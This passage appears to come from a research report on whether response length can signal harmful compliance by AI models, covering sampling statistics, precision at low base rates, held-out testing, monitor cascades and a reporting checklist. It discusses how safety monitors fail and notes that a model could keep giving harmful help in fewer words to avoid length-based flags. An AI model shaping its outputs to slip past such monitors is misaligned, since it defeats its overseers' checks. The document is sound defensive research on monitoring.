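### Analysis by assignment

Comparing attempts by the reasoning a model actually used, instead of by its assigned limit, can create a false effect.

Suppose a team makes 100 attempts with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens and 100 with a limit of 8,000. In half of each group, the model leans towards refusing from the start, reasons for 300 tokens and complies 10% of the time. In the other half, it leans towards complying, uses every token allowed and complies 70% of the time. The limit has no effect on compliance, so both groups contain 40 compliances.

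The analyst might group the attempts by how many reasoning tokens the model actually used. Of the 50 attempts that used more than 1,000 tokens, 35 (70%) were compliances, compared with 45 (30%) of the other 150. More reasoning then seems to raise compliance by 40 percentage points, even though the assigned limit made no difference. The same error can occur if the analyst drops attempts in which a model ignored the requested length.

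Comparing the groups as assigned estimates the effect of setting the limit, which a developer can control. If the limit barely changes how much a model reasons, this comparison will show little effect even if reasoning matters.

### The cost of rare outcomes

Within-cell comparisons need cells with both outcomes, which are scarce when compliance is rare. The table shows the chance of getting one:

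| Compliance rate in the cell | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

With 10 attempts, a cell with a 5% compliance rate contains both outcomes only 40% of the time. A 90% chance of seeing both takes 45 attempts at that rate and 230 at a 1% rate.

Many prompts have even lower rates of harmful compliance. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of their 313 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% with a single response to 74.0% with all 10,000. Judge errors could explain some of this increase, since a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of refusals would produce about ten false compliances per prompt. Very large samples of rare outcomes therefore need an extremely accurate judge, or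 a person to check every apparent compliance.

Lowering the temperature makes mixed cells even rarer. Larsen found that only 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across five attempts at a temperature of 0. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed did so only because the judging was inconsistent.

Suppose a team sends 200 prompts to eight models ten times each, for 16,000 responses. Each combination of prompt and model is a cell, and if a fifth of the 1,600 cells contain both outcomes, 320 are usable. Taking one random pair of responses with opposite outcomes from each usable cell gives an AUROC with a margin of error of about ±0.055, or somewhat more if results for the same prompt are similar across models. That is enough to detect a moderate signal averaged across the models. But each model has only about 40 usable cells, which gives a margin of about ±0.15.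 Reducing this to ±0.05 would take about 1,900 prompts per model.

The assigned comparisons also need more responses when the outcome is rare. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a reasoning limit halves the compliance rate, a team needs about 200 responses per group if the original rate is 20%, but about 2,300 if it is 2%. These figures assume that responses are independent.

A pilot can reduce the number of attempts needed. The team makes a few attempts at many prompts, keeps the cells that contain both outcomes, and collects new attempts for those. The final analysis should use only the new attempts, because judging errors will have made some cells look mixed when they were not. The result then applies only to borderline prompts, where a model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses.

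## Using an indicator in monitoring

Even if length separates compliances from refusals within cells, it may be of little use to a monitor, because nearly every response in ordinary traffic answers a harmless request. Its usefulness depends mostly on how many of its flags are false and on what it adds to the checks a service already runs.

### How many flags are false

*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that really are compliances. It depends on the *base rate* $\pi$, the share of all responses that are compliances. If a rule flags a share $t$ of compliances and a share $f$ of everything else, then

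$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The 661-token cutoff from Failure-First flags 62.9% of compliances and 37.3% of refusals. On the project's own records, where 46% are compliances, 59% of its flags are correct. If a service returned 10,000 responses, of which 100 were compliances, the cutoff would flag 63 of the 100 and 3,693 of the other 9,900, so only 1.7% of its flags would be correct.

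| Base rate | Precision | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 59% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 16% | 5 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 592 |

The AUROC is 0.651 in every row because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, since the true rate is rarely known exactly.

In Failure-First's data, 41% of flags are false (about 355 of 857), not roughly one in three as the paper states. The mistake may come from using the percentage of refusals that are flagged, which is 37%, instead of the percentage of flags that are wrong.

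Failure-First uses a cutoff of 661 tokens because that cutoff maximises $t - f$, which weights a percentage point of $t$ and a percentage point of $f$ equally. At a 1% base rate, a point of $f$ is 99 responses in 10,000, while a point of $t$ is one response. Raising the cutoff to 1,500 tokens barely helps, since the rule then catches 33% of compliances and flags 14% of refusals, for a precision of 2.3%. If the rule still caught 62.9% of compliances, $f$ would have to fall from 37.3% to about 0.6% for half its flags to be correct.

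### Ordinary answers are a different population

These calculations assume that the rule flags ordinary answers as often as it flags refusals. Failure-First did not test this, because its records are responses to adversarial prompts. In ordinary traffic, most responses that aren't harmful compliances are helpful answers, which are long for the same reason that harmful compliances are.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected 2,155 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 models. The median response was 561 tokens long, only 100 below the 661-token cutoff, and some responses exceeded 2,000. One person who asked what to do in Paris got an itinerary of about 1,500 words. If 45% of harmless answers exceeded the cutoff, precision at a 1% base rate would fall from 1.7% to 1.4%. The real share will differ between services.

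Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test's accuracy can change with the mix of people who take it. For example, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest weeks of pregnancy.

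They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a comparison of infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients, it detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the others. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time under the first pair of figures but only 50% under the second. A doctor who corrected for the base rate but still used the hospital figures would therefore be overconfident.

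*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) uses the term *spectrum bias* when such differences also change the likelihood ratio. For a positive result, this ratio is $t/f$, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of compliance. For the 661-token cutoff, it is 1.69 against refusals, but it would be 1.40 if 45% of harmless answers exceeded the cutoff.

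According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test typically misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms when it is used in a population with less disease. Response length may not follow this pattern. Healthy people in the general population are often further from the diagnostic borderline than healthy people in a clinic, but a long helpful answer looks more like harmful compliance than a refusal does.

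How well an indicator works can also depend on the kind of request. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.782 overall but 0.449 for narrow questions with short answers. A test set for a safety monitor therefore needs harmless requests that call for the same form of answer as the harmful ones, such as step-by-step instructions.

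### Testing on groups the rule has not seen

Splitting records at random makes almost any detector look better than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

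Many of the datasets Fomin used were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could succeed by recognising which dataset an example came from. A single token count contains much less information about the source than the activations Fomin used, but an analyst can still choose a cutoff that works only for the models and prompts in one log.

| Hold out | Keep together | Problem this can reveal |
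|---|---|---|
| Whole models | All versions and endpoints of a model | A new model writes at a different length |
| Whole providers | All endpoints a provider runs | Token counts or length limits differ |
| Prompt families | A request and all its rewordings | The rule works only for familiar requests |
| Later dates | All records after a chosen day | Models, prompts or judges have changed |

To support the claim that an indicator transfers, one test should hold out models and prompts together. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* shows why both matter. Seven models answered the same 6,000 prompts, and 509 of the prompts produced a harmful response from at least one model. Of those 509, 159 produced one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

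An indicator that works on one kind of text can fail badly on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Two standard designs missed 10% and 14% of attacks in new short prompts, but 88% and 99% of those in very long prompts. The design the researchers selected missed 3% of attacks in the very long prompts.

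Each model also needs its own cutoff, because the ratio of compliance length to refusal length varies so much between models. Even when models are grouped by provider, the best cutoffs in the Failure-First data range from 269 to 3,192 tokens. One way to set the cutoff for a new model is to collect its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts from the service's own traffic and use the length that only 1% exceed. This method requires no examples of compliance, and the false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points. But it doesn't show whether the rule detects harmful compliance. If a model's compliances are no longer than its ordinary answers, the rule will flag only about 1% of them.

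### What length adds to other checks

Length is useful in monitoring to the extent that it improves on predictions the service can already make, as in the earlier test against a prompt-and-model baseline. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* applies the same comparison to new disease markers. In monitoring, the baseline should usually include a content classifier as well as the prompt and model.

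A classifier that reads the response is hard to improve on. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, where 3.6% of test responses were harmful, four classifiers had a precision of 46% to 49% when given only the prompt and 58% to 64% when given the response too. To be useful, length would have to improve on the 58% to 64%. The study may overstate the gain from reading the response, because it didn't train separate classifiers on prompts alone.

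An extra signal helps most when its errors differ from those of the existing monitor. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors at a shared false-alarm rate of 1%. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, and most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Length may well produce the same errors as a content classifier. In *TRACE* (2026), most false alarms from two monitors on one benchmark came from the longest fifth of safe responses, so adding length as a signal could increase them.

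Karne also argues that a monitor should be judged on the requests the model answers, because catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. The monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Response length has a different weakness. A long response mainly shows that the model answered, and in ordinary traffic it nearly always does. A fair test of length is whether it separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

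Developers of content classifiers should also report how well length alone performs. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of detectors for false statements, length alone often did as well as more sophisticated methods.

### Length as a cheap first stage

Failure-First proposes using length to decide which responses to send to a classifier that needs more compute. This arrangement, called a *cascade*, can save much of that compute if the first stage is good.

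*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic tested on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. The probe and the classifier made fairly independent errors, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

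Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe that passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone, though the difference was uncertain, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Response length is a much weaker first-stage filter than either probe. At a 1% base rate, the 661-token cutoff would send 38% of responses to the classifier and miss 37% of compliances. Lowering the cutoff to 400 tokens would send 51% and still miss 24%. Failure-First puts the cost of a model classifier at $0.001 to $0.01 per response. For 10,000 responses, the 661-token cutoff would therefore save $6 to $62 and miss 37 compliances, which is at most $1.70 saved per missed compliance.

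*WebOverlay* (2026) reports a similar failure in detecting pop-ups on web pages. A lightweight first stage forwarded 47% of pages, but these contained only 69% of the pop-ups. The paper recommends running the stronger model on every page when misses have serious consequences.

A first stage can also fail to forward a kind of attack that the second stage would have caught. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades for malicious web requests on a family of attacks absent from training. The main classifier, used alone, caught 99% of them. Adding a first stage that forwarded 20% of traffic reduced this to 19% with one first-stage model and 79% with another. With a third model, which was trained on no attacks and forwarded unusual requests, the cascade caught 97%. The held-out tests above should therefore cover the whole cascade as well as its parts.

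Length is safer to use for choosing which responses to review. With the rates assumed here, 1.7% of flagged responses and 0.6% of unflagged ones are cases of harmful compliance. A team that cannot review every response could read more of the long ones, provided it keeps sampling the short ones.

### When the writing style changes

An indicator that is an effect of compliance also depends on how the model writes. Suppose a model's refusals are 60 tokens long and its compliances 900, so the 661-token cutoff separates them perfectly. If the developer then trains the model to explain its refusals and they grow to 800 tokens, the rule flags every refusal too. If the developer instead makes the model brief and its compliances shrink to 300 tokens, the rule flags nothing. The model complies equally often in all three cases, but in the last one the developer could mistake the absence of flags for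 an improvement in safety.

Both kinds of change are realistic. Zhang and colleagues changed the length of refusals through training. In *RECOM* (2026), five models told to answer in under 50 words averaged about 12 to 33 words, far too few for a 661-token cutoff to flag.

If a monitor uses answer length as an indicator of harmful compliance, penalising long answers in training would reduce the number of flags but not necessarily the harm, because the model could learn to give the same harmful help in fewer words.

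A service that uses response length as a sign of harmful compliance should rerun a fixed set of prompts after every update to the model or its settings. The set should include both harmless prompts and prompts that the model reliably refuses, because the lengths of answers and refusals can change independently. If the share of responses above the length cutoff changes in either group, the old false-alarm rate no longer applies.

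### What to ask of a claimed signal

Medicine has reporting standards for diagnostic tests. One of them, STARD 2015, asks for a table of test results against true diagnoses, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*. Even so, *TRIAGE*, a review of medical AI, finds that papers often leave out how they chose a threshold, handled missing data or obtained their datasets. Anyone who claims that a logged quantity signals harmful compliance should report:

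1. The exact claim (pool, cell, transfer or causal) and its estimand.
2. The source of the prompts, and the models, providers, settings and dates.
3. The number of records dropped or missing the field, by model and label.
4. Who or what judged the responses, with error rates from hand labels in each length band.
5. The result within cells and for each model, with the number of cells that contain both labels.
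6. Confidence intervals that keep responses to the same prompt together.
7. The cutoff, how the analyst chose it, and the counts of flagged and unflagged responses for each label.
8. Results on held-out models, providers, prompt families and dates.
9. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, including harmless requests for long answers, and the precision at several base rates.
10. The improvement over a content classifier that already has the prompt and the model's identity, at the same false-alarm rate.
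11. The model versions and length settings that the result covers, and what change would require a new calibration.
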